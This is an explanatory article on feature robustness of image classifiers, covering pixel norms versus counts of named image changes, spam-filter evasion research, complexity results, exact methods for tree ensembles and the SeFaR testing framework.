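# Feature robustness of image classifiers: how many named changes to an image it takes to change the label

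## What is counted, and why pixel distance is not enough

The feature robustness of an image is the smallest number of features an attacker must change before a classifier labels it differently. A feature here is a property with an ordinary name and an adjustable amount, such as brightness, rotation, or how much of the object is covered. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog". If a small rotation alone changes the label to "cat", the image has a feature robustness of one. If no single change to a feature changes the label, but rotating and darkening the image together does, its feature robustness is two.

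An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers that engineers set by fitting the formula to labelled examples. The network receives each picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

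### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier that does well on ordinary test pictures can still fail on a picture that somebody has altered slightly on purpose. Under the usual definition, given in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), an altered picture is an adversarial example if the classifier labels it differently from the original and the two look similar to a person. Anyone can check the labels by running the classifier on both pictures. Similarity is much harder to define, because nobody has an exact definition that captures human perception. Researchers therefore use a measurable substitute, and their choice determines what a robustness test can find.

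It also matters who is assumed to be changing the image. Security researchers describe the attacker a system should withstand in a threat model. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) bases its threat model on the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. For an image classifier, the goal may be any wrong label or a particular one. Knowledge can range from a full copy of the network's parameters to only the labels returned for images the attacker submits, and this affects which attacks are possible. An attacker needs the parameters to follow the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the image raises the classifier's error fastest), but can try a few hundred rotations using only the returned labels.

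Capability covers what the attacker may alter and by how much. Some attackers can tamper with a classifier's training data, but the attacker in a feature robustness test can alter only the image given to a trained classifier. Most of the literature limits the allowed alterations to the image in terms of pixels.

### Pixel norms

A pixel norm measures how far apart two pictures are, number by number. Write x for the original picture, x′ for the altered one, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ for their values at position i. Four norms are in common use:

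- L∞ is the largest change to any single value: max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².
- L1 is the sum of all the changes: Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- L0 is the number of values (or, in some papers, pixels) that changed at all.

The tester picks a norm and a small limit ε, and the attacker may use any image whose distance from the original is at most ε. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) uses ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 under L∞, which is about eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

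The convention is to set a small limit on distance in a pixel norm, because pictures that are close enough in that norm look alike, as the definition requires. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that pictures can also look alike when they are far apart in the norm.

A brightness shift can be large in pixel distance even when it barely changes what a person sees. If 0.1 is added to every value in a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, and no value was above 0.9, a person sees the same dog in slightly stronger light. The L∞ distance is 0.1, more than three times the limit of 0.031. The L2 distance is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, while noise within the L∞ limit has an L2 distance of at most 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7. The L0 distance is the largest possible, because all 3,072 values changed.

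Rotation exceeds the limit of 0.031 by even more. Suppose a picture of the same size is white in its upper half and black in its lower half, and is rotated by five degrees about its centre. Fifteen pixels to the side of the centre, the boundary between white and black moves by 15 × tan 5°, or about 1.3 pixels. On one side of the picture, a pixel just inside the black half therefore changes from 0 to 1, some 32 times the limit. A one-degree rotation moves the boundary by about 0.26 of a pixel, and after the usual blending of neighbouring pixels the value there changes by about 0.26, still eight times the limit. A rotation of roughly an eighth of a degree is enough to reach the limit.

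Raising ε enough to allow the rotation would not fix this. The L∞ distance between any two pictures is at most 1, so a limit large enough for the five-degree rotation would also let the attacker replace the picture of the dog with a photograph of a cat.

The conclusion also holds for real photographs, which have softer edges than a black-and-white test card. Rowe and colleagues rotated, shifted and scaled the entire CIFAR-10 test set and measured the L1, L2 and L∞ distances between each transformed picture and its original. None of the transformed pictures fell within the pixel-norm limits.

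### Passing a pixel test and failing a rotation

This matters because classifiers that withstand pixel noise do not withstand every other kind of change. Rowe and colleagues trained the same network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then attacked each version with pixel noise and, separately, with rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The figures below show the percentage of test pictures each version still labelled correctly. Both specially trained versions used the setting that put the most weight on robustness.

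| Training | Unaltered pictures | Pixel noise (L∞ up to 0.031) | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.68 | 0.00 | 25.94 |
| Against pixel noise | 84.92 | 53.01 | 18.51 |
| Against rotation and shift | 94.91 | 0.00 | 81.98 |

Training a classifier against pixel noise made it much more robust to pixel noise, but somewhat less robust to rotation and shift than ordinary training did. The version that handled rotation and shift best failed on every picture under noise. Engstrom and colleagues had found much the same a few years earlier and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent. A pixel-norm result alone is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier handles a tilted camera.

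These are small pictures and fairly old networks, but newer models have a similar weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models that were state of the art at the time and found that moving the picture by one pixel significantly changed its representation, the network's internal description of the picture, for approximately 40% of test images. This is not an error rate, because the representation can change without the label changing. They also propose a remedy that reduces the share of images on which a one-pixel shift can fool the model to below 5%, but lowers accuracy by 1%. The weakness looks fixable, but somebody has to test for it first, and a test with a small L∞ limit would exclude most such shifts.

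### Counting named changes instead

The alternative to pixel distance is to describe the attacker's options in terms a person would use. The tester lists the features the attacker may change, called the feature set, and gives each one a range that includes no change. The attacker may then change any of these features by any amount within its range. The test result is the number of features the attacker had to change to change the label.

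Feature robustness counts named changes, whereas the L0 norm counts changed pixel values. A rotation changes nearly every pixel value but counts as one feature. Changing twenty scattered pixels gives a small L0 distance but may not correspond to any feature on the list.

Engstrom and colleagues came close to such a count with a list of two changes, rotation and shift. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, and tried a grid of combinations on each test image. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained in the ordinary way, labelled 92.6% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.2% when the attacker could only shift the images, to 24.7% when it could only rotate them, and to 2.8% when it could do both. They also sorted the images by whether one transformation was enough to fool the classifier or both were needed, which, for this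 list and these ranges, separates a feature robustness of one from a feature robustness of two.

Counting features avoids the need to convert between different kinds of change. A single distance covering both rotation and brightness would require the tester to decide how many degrees of rotation equal a 10% rise in brightness, and there is no obvious answer. However, the count ignores the size of each change, so a barely visible rotation and one at the edge of its allowed range both score one. Only the ranges keep the changes reasonable. The count also depends on how the tester defines the features. Engstrom and colleagues describe their transformation with three numbers (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift), so an attack that uses all three scores two if "shift" is one feature and three if the horizontal and vertical shifts are separate features.

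### The spam filter ancestry

Counting changes in this way began in work on filters for spam and network intrusions. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) credits Lowd and Meek with first posing, in 2005, the general problem of how someone can get a message past a filter with close to the least possible effort, using few trial messages. Effort could be measured in several ways, and Biggio, Fumera and Roli used a count in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks*, a 2009 conference paper. They define a classifier's hardness of evasion as the average, over attack samples, of the smallest number of features the attacker has to modify to get through. They counted features because in practice it is often very difficult to say how much more effort it takes to modify one feature than another.

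Their simplified spam filter illustrates the definition. It has a list of rules and flags an email as spam when at least t of them fire. If k rules fire, and k is at least t, the sender must stop k − t + 1 of them from firing to get the email through. With a threshold of five and seven rules firing, that is three. Spam that the filter already misses counts as zero, and the hardness of evasion is the average of these counts over all spam.

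Biggio and colleagues then measured hardness of evasion on SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, with 549 of its rules and 55,419 real emails. The single filter missed only 3.6% of spam, but its hardness of evasion was 1.37, meaning that a sender who knew the filter had to get past one or two rules on average. When they split the rules among three smaller classifiers and flagged an email if any one classifier identified it as spam, the figure rose to 3.01, and with ten classifiers it rose to 3.25. The share of missed spam also rose, to 5.2% and 5.7%. Accuracy on ordinary mail and difficulty of evasion are therefore separate quantities, and here one fell as the other rose. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem, in which cutting a filter's vocabulary may leave its accuracy the same but reduce the number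 of words a spammer has to change.

In a 2014 paper, Biggio, Fumera and Roli capped the number of words that a spammer could insert or disguise, then raised the cap step by step. Eight filters that performed almost identically on unaltered mail deteriorated at very different speeds, and all the spam got through at somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words, depending on the filter. This doesn't show that these filters were tougher than the one with a count of 1.37, because that figure is an average minimum, while 30 to 50 is the point of total failure. The features also differed, since the 1.37 counts SpamAssassin's rules and the 30 to 50 counts individual words. A count is almost meaningless without its list of features, for images as much as for spam.

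However, two things that make the attack simple for spam filters do not hold for image classifiers. A word filter takes words as its inputs, and the linear filters in the 2014 study add up a weight for each word, so the best attack on them is to change words in order of weight, heaviest first. An image classifier takes pixels as its inputs, so a change such as rotation has no weight to look up and the attacker has to search.

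The other difference is in why the number of changes should measure how much an attacker loses by making them. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) gives the standard reason for spam, which is that a heavily modified message conveys the spammer's offer less well. This seems to me at best only partly true for pictures. A photograph that is slightly turned, slightly brighter and slightly blurred may be perfectly recognisable, while a single change that covers the object completely ruins it. Whether people who attack image classifiers in practice are limited in how many changes they can make is a separate question.

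### Other meanings of "feature robustness"

The term "feature robustness" has also been used for a distance, which is easy to confuse with the count. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) defines a "feature robustness problem" in which the features are separate groups of pixels, such as the sky or the grass in a photograph, and uses a two-player game to compute the distance. In a simplified example from the paper, an attacker must alter three pixels if confined to the sky or the cat, four if confined to the trees and five if confined to the grass. The answer is five, the distance for the most resistant region, and it does not measure how many regions an attacker needs to alter.

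In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) use "feature" for a pattern in the data that helps to predict the label. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", which predict well but are easily disrupted by small perturbations and make no sense to people. Researchers still dispute how far this explanation applies, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not directly use such patterns. A tester cannot adjust a feature of this kind directly, so it cannot appear on the tester's list.

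### No agreed protocol

Researchers have not agreed on a single protocol for counting named changes to an image. Robustness testing in general has a similar problem. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 400 papers and lists standardised procedures or effective benchmarks among the field's open needs.

Two results already mentioned show the practical effect. Engstrom and colleagues and Rowe and colleagues both attacked ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Accuracy fell to 2.8% in the first study and 25.9% in the second. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles for each shift and Rowe and colleagues tried 12, which may explain part of the gap. The networks also differed, and the published figures do not show how much each difference contributed.

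## Defining the number for one image and for a test set

A formal definition of "the smallest number of features" settles the order in which changes are applied and what to record when no combination of them changes the label. Without one, two testers could report different numbers for the same image and classifier.

### One image

The definition uses a classifier f, an image x and a feature set F. Each feature i in F has an operation Tᵢ, which changes that feature by a chosen amount, and a range Θᵢ of permitted amounts, which always includes one that leaves the image unchanged. For rotation, the operation turns the image, and the range might run from −10 to +10 degrees.

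Take any subset S of the feature set. The attacker chooses an order for the features in S and an amount for each, applies the operations one after another, and gives the resulting picture x′ to the classifier. S works if at least one choice of order and amounts makes f(x′) differ from f(x). The feature robustness of the image is the size of the smallest subset that works:

r(x) = min { |S| : S ⊆ F and S works }

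If no subset works, not even the whole feature set, r(x) is infinite.

The order matters because swapping two image operations can change the result. For example, raising the brightness of a pixel from 0.8 by 0.3 takes it to 1.1, which the image format cuts off at 1. Halving the contrast then moves it halfway towards mid-grey (0.5), to 0.75. In the opposite order, the pixel goes to 0.65 and then to 0.95. A tester who allows only one order gives the attacker fewer options, so the resulting number may be too high but never too low.

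If an attacker can change the label using a set of features, they can also do so using any larger set that contains it, because they can leave the extra features unchanged. However, a set that stops working when any feature is removed is not necessarily the smallest set that works. Suppose that changing brightness and contrast together changes the label, but changing only one of them does not. Suppose also that covering part of the object is enough to change the label. The attacker cannot drop either feature from the pair, but the feature robustness is one because covering part of the object works without any other change.

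### A curve for the test set

A test set usually contains some images that the classifier gets wrong before anyone alters them. An attacker gains nothing by changing a wrong label, and may even correct it. The simplest convention is to give these images a feature robustness of zero, as Biggio and colleagues did for spam that the filter already missed. The feature robustness curve is then the share of test images that survive a given number of changes:

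R(k) = (number of test images with r(x) > k) ÷ (number of test images)

Suppose a tester gets the results below for 100 images and a feature set of five: brightness, contrast, saturation, rotation and occlusion (covering part of the object).

| Most features the attacker may change | Images still labelled correctly | Images lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 (wrong from the start) |
| 1 | 75 | 20 |
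| 2 | 45 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 22 | 2 |

The right-hand column gives the number of images with each value of r(x). Twenty images have a feature robustness of one, thirty have two, and so on. The 22 images that keep their label through all five changes have infinite feature robustness.

The curve can never rise, because an attacker who may change up to three features can choose to change only two. Any image that fails at a limit of two therefore also fails at a limit of three. If a measured curve rises, the tester's search missed an attack at the higher limit that it found at the lower one.

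R(0) is ordinary accuracy, here 95%. R(1) is robust accuracy when the attacker picks the best single change for each image separately, which is a harder test than applying the same feature to every image. Suppose rotation alone fools the classifier on 12 of the 95 correctly classified images, occlusion alone fools it on 8 others, and no other feature alone fools it on any. Accuracy is 83% under rotation and 87% under occlusion, but R(1) is 75%, because the attacker can rotate the 12 and occlude the 8.

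By the same reasoning, R(1) for the network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked is at most 24.7%, its accuracy under rotation alone. R(1) is lower if a shift changed the label of any image that the network still classified correctly under rotation.

### Why there is a median but no mean

Testers often want a single number, such as the median, instead of a curve. In the example, 95 images start with the correct label. Sorted from lowest to highest feature robustness, the first 20 have a value of one and the next 30 have a value of two. The middle image is the 48th, so the median is two. The table also shows this, since two is the first limit at which no more than half of the 95 images keep the correct label.

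The mean is infinite because 22 of the 95 values are infinite. Leaving those images out gives an average of 159 ÷ 73, or about 2.18, but this average can fall when the classifier improves. Suppose better training makes the eight images with values of four and five impossible to flip. The classifier is now strictly more robust, yet the average over the remaining 65 images is 125 ÷ 65, or about 1.92. Replacing infinity with a finite number is no better, because the mean then depends on an arbitrary choice. It is 3.06 if the 22 images count as six and 3.99 if they count as ten.

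Some researchers can report a mean because none of their counts is infinite. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) studied small networks that tell handwritten 1s from 2s in pictures of 16 by 16 pixels, each either black or white. They counted the fewest pixels an attacker must flip to change the label. Each pixel is a "feature" here, because this literature uses that word for any input to a classifier. Because the attacker may flip any pixels, they can reach every possible picture, and the count is infinite only if the classifier gives every picture the same label. When the attacker can only change named features within limited ranges, the count can be infinite even if the classifier gives some pictures different labels.

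Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design from different random starting points. Their accuracies were close, at 98.18% and 96.93%, but changing a test image's label took an average of 4.47 flips for one network and 2.61 for the other.

They also averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible black-and-white pictures, and the figures became 11.77 and 3.62. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) calls the average over a test set "sample-based" robustness and the average over all possible inputs "model-based" robustness. Sample-based robustness is more useful for image classifiers, because nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ pictures look like static and no camera would produce them.

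### Minimum change required

Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no features of this kind, where changing a feature means flipping it. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used diagrams of yes-or-no tests to verify how classifiers behave, and later papers take their definition of robustness from this work. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use the name "minimum change required" for the problem of deciding, given a classifier, an input and a number k, whether flipping at most k features can change the label. Their example is an author who wants to know the smallest change to a rejected paper that would make an automated journal editor accept it.

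The difficulty depends on the type of classifier. A decision tree reaches its label through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a free binary decision diagram is a more general version in which branches may merge but no path tests the same feature twice. Barceló and colleagues solve the problem for both by working upwards from the labels at the ends of the branches:

1. Give each end label a cost of 0 if it differs from the input's current label, and infinity if it is the same.
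2. At each test, compare the cost of the branch the input already follows with 1 plus the cost of the other branch, and keep the smaller number.
3. The number at the topmost test is the smallest number of flips.

Suppose a tree tests whether a picture is rotated and, if it is, whether it is dark. The tree outputs "cat" if both are true and "dog" otherwise. For an upright, bright picture, the darkness test gets a value of 1, because one change there leads to "cat". At the rotation test, the current branch gets a value of infinity because it never leads to "cat", and the other branch gets 1 + 1, so the smallest number of changes is two. The calculation visits each part of the diagram once, so its running time grows in proportion to the diagram's size.

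The number is just as easy to find for a perceptron. Like the linear spam filters, a perceptron adds up one weight for each feature that is present and compares the total with a threshold, so the attacker again starts with the flips that push the total furthest towards the other label. For example, suppose the weights are 3, −5 and −2, the first and third features are present, and the classifier adds a constant of 5 and answers "yes" if the result is at least zero. The total starts at 3 − 2 + 5 = 6. Switching on the second feature lowers it to 1, and then switching off the first lowers it to −2, so changing the label takes two flips.

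### Why neural networks are hard

For neural networks with at least one layer between input and output, Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem "minimum change required" is NP-complete. Running the network quickly checks a proposed set of flips, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A method that did would lead to fast methods for every other problem in the class NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

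The proof translates vertex cover, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. Given a map of towns joined by roads, the task is to choose at most k towns so that every road has a chosen town at one or both ends. Barceló and colleagues build a network with one yes-or-no feature per town, where "yes" means the town is chosen. The network outputs "yes" if every road has a chosen town at one or both ends.

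Ordinary network units can compute this rule. A ReLU, a standard unit, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, relu(1 − a) computes "not a", and relu(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". Combining these gives "or", since "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)".

If we start with no towns chosen, the network answers "no" on any map that has a road. The fewest flips that change this answer equal the fewest towns that cover every road, which is two for three towns joined in a triangle. A fast method for minimum change required would therefore solve vertex cover quickly on any map, and vertex cover is NP-complete.

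The proof concerns the worst case, and its networks are built from maps of roads rather than trained on photographs, so the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions and with limited weight precision, the problem is harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6 when k is treated as a small number.

A successful attack with two flips proves that the count is at most two, but to prove that the count is at least three, a tester must rule out every set of one or two flips. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether the count is at least k is coNP-complete. This means that a set of fewer than k flips that changes the label is quick to check, but there may be no short proof that no such set exists.

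Even deciding whether the count is infinite is difficult. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* that finding the nearest input with a different label is NP-hard for random forests and several kinds of neural network. In their construction, such an input exists only if a certain logical formula has a solution, so a fast method for telling finite counts from infinite ones would also solve an NP-complete problem.

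### Exact counts for forests

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. Voting makes the problem much harder than it is for a single tree. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares single classifiers with groups of them. The following summary combines its findings with those of Barceló and colleagues. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the classifier's size.

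| Classifier | Finding the smallest number of flips |
|---|---|
| One decision tree | Fast |
| One linear model | Fast |
| A fixed number of voting trees | Fast, but the power rises with the number of trees |
| Any number of voting trees | NP-complete |
| Two voting linear models | NP-complete |
| Neural network | NP-complete |

An input ends at one leaf (end point) in each tree, so a straightforward method checks every combination of leaves. A computer can easily check the 4,096 combinations for three trees with 16 leaves each, but a hundred such trees have about 10¹²⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

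Forests of that size can still be handled in many cases. Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, convert the forest into a logical circuit, using a network that sorts the trees' votes so that the circuit can test for a majority. They then rewrite the circuit so that it gives, for any input, an exact condition for that input's current label, built from "and" and "or".

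The smallest number of changes follows from this condition by simple arithmetic. Making a single requirement false takes one change. An "and" is false as soon as one of its parts is, so it takes the smaller of the two parts' numbers. An "or" is false only when both parts are, so the two numbers are added. The method ensures that the two parts of an "or" never share a feature, since otherwise the sum would count some changes twice. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier flags a patient as susceptible to a disease because she is at least 55 and either has blood type A or is overweight. Making the "or" false takes two changes, but changing her age takes only one, so the smallest number is one.

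Ji and Darwiche applied the method to forests of 9 to 100 trees on 19 datasets of tabular data. The average number of changes needed on each dataset ranged from 1.00 to 1.90. A forest that detected forged banknotes was 96.6% accurate, but changing one of its four measurements was enough to flip its decisions. The counts are probably low partly because a changed feature may take any value. Restricting changes to narrow ranges would give the same or higher counts. Preparing the circuits took between half a second and nearly 53 minutes per class, and the slowest was for a forest of only 25 trees.

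Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, use a general-purpose constraint solver to find the smallest change and prove that no smaller one exists. Size can be measured by the number of features changed or by the total amount of change. In their main tests, which used total amount and groups of 100 trees, the solver found a provably optimal answer for more than 99% of inputs within 15 minutes. Optimal answers were not always realistic. On a dataset of seed measurements, only 18% passed a check for outliers before the researchers made passing it a requirement.

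### From flips to amounts

Much of this also applies to features such as rotation and brightness. The count is still the size of the smallest set of changes that gives the image a different label, and it is infinite if no set does. A successful attack is still easy to check. However, the sources of difficulty are different.

With yes-or-no pixels, the main obstacle is the number of sets to test. A picture of 256 pixels has about 8.8 billion sets of exactly five pixels, but a list of five named features has only 32 subsets, including the empty one. If each named feature were a switch with a single "on" setting, a tester could find r(x) for any neural network by running it 32 times, or 326 times to cover every order of applying the changes. The NP-completeness result doesn't prevent this, because it concerns feature lists of unlimited length.

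But an image can be rotated by any angle. Rotation and brightness together allow infinitely many pictures, one for every combination of angle and brightness, and the set of these two changes works if any of those pictures gets a different label. The difficulty is now in deciding whether a given set works rather than in choosing one.

This problem does not arise for forests, although they also have continuous features. If the trees in a forest compare brightness only with 0.4 and 0.7, any two values between those thresholds lead to the same leaf in every tree, so the tester only needs to try one value from each of the three intervals. Khouna and colleagues rely on this to keep their answers exact, and Ji and Darwiche treat continuous features in the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also attributes the success of exact methods on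 tree ensembles to the ensembles' structure.

The shortcut works only if the classifier tests the named feature directly. A neural network that receives pixels contains no list of angles at which its label can change. Khouna and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers other than tree ensembles would need something other than their intervals.

A tester can still search a grid, for example by trying rotations in two-degree steps at ten levels of brightness. Any label change found on the grid is a real attack and gives an upper bound on r(x). But if every picture on the grid keeps its label, the label may still change at an angle between two grid points, so the failed search does not give a lower bound.

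## Choosing which features the attacker may change

Adding a feature to the tester's list can lower an image's count but never raise it, so a short or badly chosen list can make a fragile classifier look robust. The five features in the example above (brightness, contrast, saturation, rotation and occlusion) are plausible, but another tester might have chosen blur, fog or an emoji pasted over the dog.

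### Where a list can come from

The easiest source of named changes is an image-editing library, a collection of ready-made functions for altering pictures. *AugLy* (Papakipos and Bitton, 2022) counts 28 operations in torchvision, 34 in its own library of the same name, 54 in Albumentations and 179 in imgaug. Each operation already has a name and adjustable settings, so the tester has little left to define.

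Function names are a poor guide to what counts as one feature. AugLy has separate functions for brightness, contrast and saturation, and a ColorJitter function that can change all three. An attacker who uses ColorJitter to change all three has changed one feature or three, depending on whether the tester counts functions or properties.

The classifier may also have been trained on these operations, because engineers routinely alter training pictures to make networks more robust. Papakipos and Bitton compared three classifiers on 250 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after applying AugLy's edits. The classifier trained on the widest range of edits withstood most of them far better than the other two, but it lost more accuracy to blur and random noise, which its training had not included. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations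 and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine training edits. For most of the changes they tested, a network made fewer errors if some of its training edits resembled the change. A classifier with a high count on familiar edits may therefore have a lower count on unfamiliar ones.

A tester who knows where the classifier will be used can instead list the conditions expected there, such as snow, fog, glare or a badly focused lens. Many researchers take such a list from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 simulated changes covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The results are then relevant to the classifier's actual use, provided that simulated changes affect it much as natural ones do.

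In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tested how well simulated changes predict the accuracy that networks lose on collections of naturally different pictures, such as sketches and objects seen from odd angles. They sorted 40 simulated changes into six categories, drew many sets of changes from them, and compared the accuracy that various networks lost on each set with the accuracy the same networks lost on the natural collections. Sets of six changes predicted the natural losses better when they covered more categories, with an average correlation of 0.668 for two categories and 0.716 for all six (1 would be perfect agreement).

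The tester can also list the edits people make to pictures. Papakipos and Bitton modelled the AugLy library on edits they saw on social media, such as adding text or emoji and placing a picture inside a screenshot. A user can get past a filter for violent images by putting an emoji on the picture, but none of the other three libraries had such overlays. A list of observed edits is the most natural source for a test about attackers, but it goes out of date.

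A 2021 competition on recognising edited copies of pictures relied heavily on AugLy, a library of image edits, but its pictures also included simple edits that AugLy lacked. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes the pictures as combining automated edits, edits by hand and edits by machine-learning models. According to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), AugLy produced about 60% of the edited pictures and people edited the other 40% by hand. *Producing augmentation-invariant embeddings from real-life imagery* (2021) describes training on every edit in AugLy, then looking through the competition's pictures and finding three kinds that the library lacked: inverting, swapping and shifting the colour channels.

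Features could also come from regions of the picture, like the sky, cat, trees and grass in Wu and colleagues' example. Regions show where a classifier is fragile, but a region becomes a feature in the sense used here only when the tester adds an operation, as in "darken the sky" or "cover the grass". The list of regions also changes from image to image, since many photographs have no sky.

Some of the properties people would name first, such as the age of a face, the colour of a car or the scene behind an object, can't be changed with a simple formula. A tester can change these with a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures, but the model may change other things too. When asked for an older face, it may also add grey hair and glasses, which the tester might have listed as separate features.

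### Which changes another tester can reproduce

Two testers can produce the same change exactly if a fixed formula defines it. One of Papakipos and Bitton's examples adds a caption band 75 pixels high, with white text on black. These settings, the text and the library's version determine the result for any picture. Other sources need more:

| Source of the feature | What a second tester needs to recreate the pictures |
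|---|---|
| Library operation | Library version, amounts, image size, order of operations and any random draws |
| Simulated camera or weather effect | The same, plus any pictures the effect pastes in |
| Edits by real users | Code for the automated edits, and the finished pictures for edits by hand |
| Region of the picture | The outline of the region in every image, and the operation applied to it |
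| Generative model | The exact model, instructions, settings and random draws, or else the finished pictures |

If a paper publishes its altered images, others can check the original result and test a second classifier on those images, but they can't apply exactly the same change to a new photograph. Publishing a formula for the change lets them do that.

### SeFaR: a hierarchy of features and a model that edits them

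Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, describe a testing framework, SeFaR, that uses generative models both to change features and to find ones that nobody listed. It starts from a definition of semantic-feature robustness in a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers. A network N is robust if

N(x) = N(Δ(x, f)) for every image x and every feature f in the set F,

where Δ(x, f) is the image after an edit to feature f. In the earlier paper the user supplied one feature, such as the thickness of a handwritten digit. The definition gives a yes or no for single features and does not count them. For a classifier and a correctly labelled image, passing it means a feature robustness of at least two.

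SeFaR extends the definition to requirements of the form "if the picture shows A, the network must do B". One driving requirement is that if a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. With φ for the condition on the picture and ψ for the condition on the network's output, whenever

φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x))

holds for the original, it must also hold for the edited picture Δ(x, f). The tester may only list features that are irrelevant to φ. A rule about stopped school buses, for example, rules out edits that turn the bus into a saloon car.

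The tester arranges the features in trees that run from general to specific. For example, "vehicle in front" divides into type and colour, which divide further into truck, bus and sedan, and into black, green, blue and so on. At each branching point, the tester marks whether the options exclude one another, as vehicle types do, or can occur together, as natural and man-made parts of a background can. The tester adds a blank entry wherever the list may be incomplete, and can combine entries from different branches, as in "green truck".

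A test then runs in rounds:

1. Take 100 pictures on which the network meets the requirement.
2. For each feature, have an image-editing model make ten edited versions of every picture, with instructions to leave everything else alone. The model is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually refining random noise, so the ten versions differ.
3. Run the network on the resulting 1,000 pictures and keep the ones where it breaks the requirement.
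4. Give each failing picture and its original to a model that answers questions about images, and ask which of the listed features changed and what else did.
5. Group descriptions with similar meanings, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and pick the most common groups.
6. Edit those more specific features in the next round.

The fourth step can find features outside the original tree. For instance, after edits to the colour of the vehicle in front, the analysis identified teal, which the researchers had not listed. After edits to the background, it identified lighting and traffic light poles.

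A feature that is common among failures may not cause them. If the editing model makes most vehicles blue, blue will be common among failures even if colour makes no difference. The next round tests whether the suspected feature matters by changing it on its own.

Mozumder and colleagues tested three networks. The driving network was not a classifier, since it output acceleration and steering. Although the paper's introduction calls the driving data real-world, the pictures came from CARLA, a driving simulator, and generative models adapted to each requirement supplied the starting pictures. A second network detected traffic cones and pedestrians for an experimental NASA rover on a campus. The third marked big rocks in photographs from NASA's Mars rovers. These are the main published figures for driving and Mars:

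| Requirement | Feature edited | Share of tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle colour: green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle colour: blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle type: truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
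| | Light from the sky and a building | 40.8% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the networks' weaknesses. The figures for lighting and poles are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Changing both caused failures on 51.3% of the pictures. If each change alone had caused failures on entirely different pictures, an attacker who picked the better single change for each picture would already succeed on 29.1% + 26.7% = 55.8% of them. Without results for each picture, we can't tell how many of the failures in the 51.3% needed both changes.

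Changing a vehicle to a green truck caused fewer failures than only making it green, because SeFaR makes both edits whenever it tests the pair. An attacker in a feature robustness test could change only the color.

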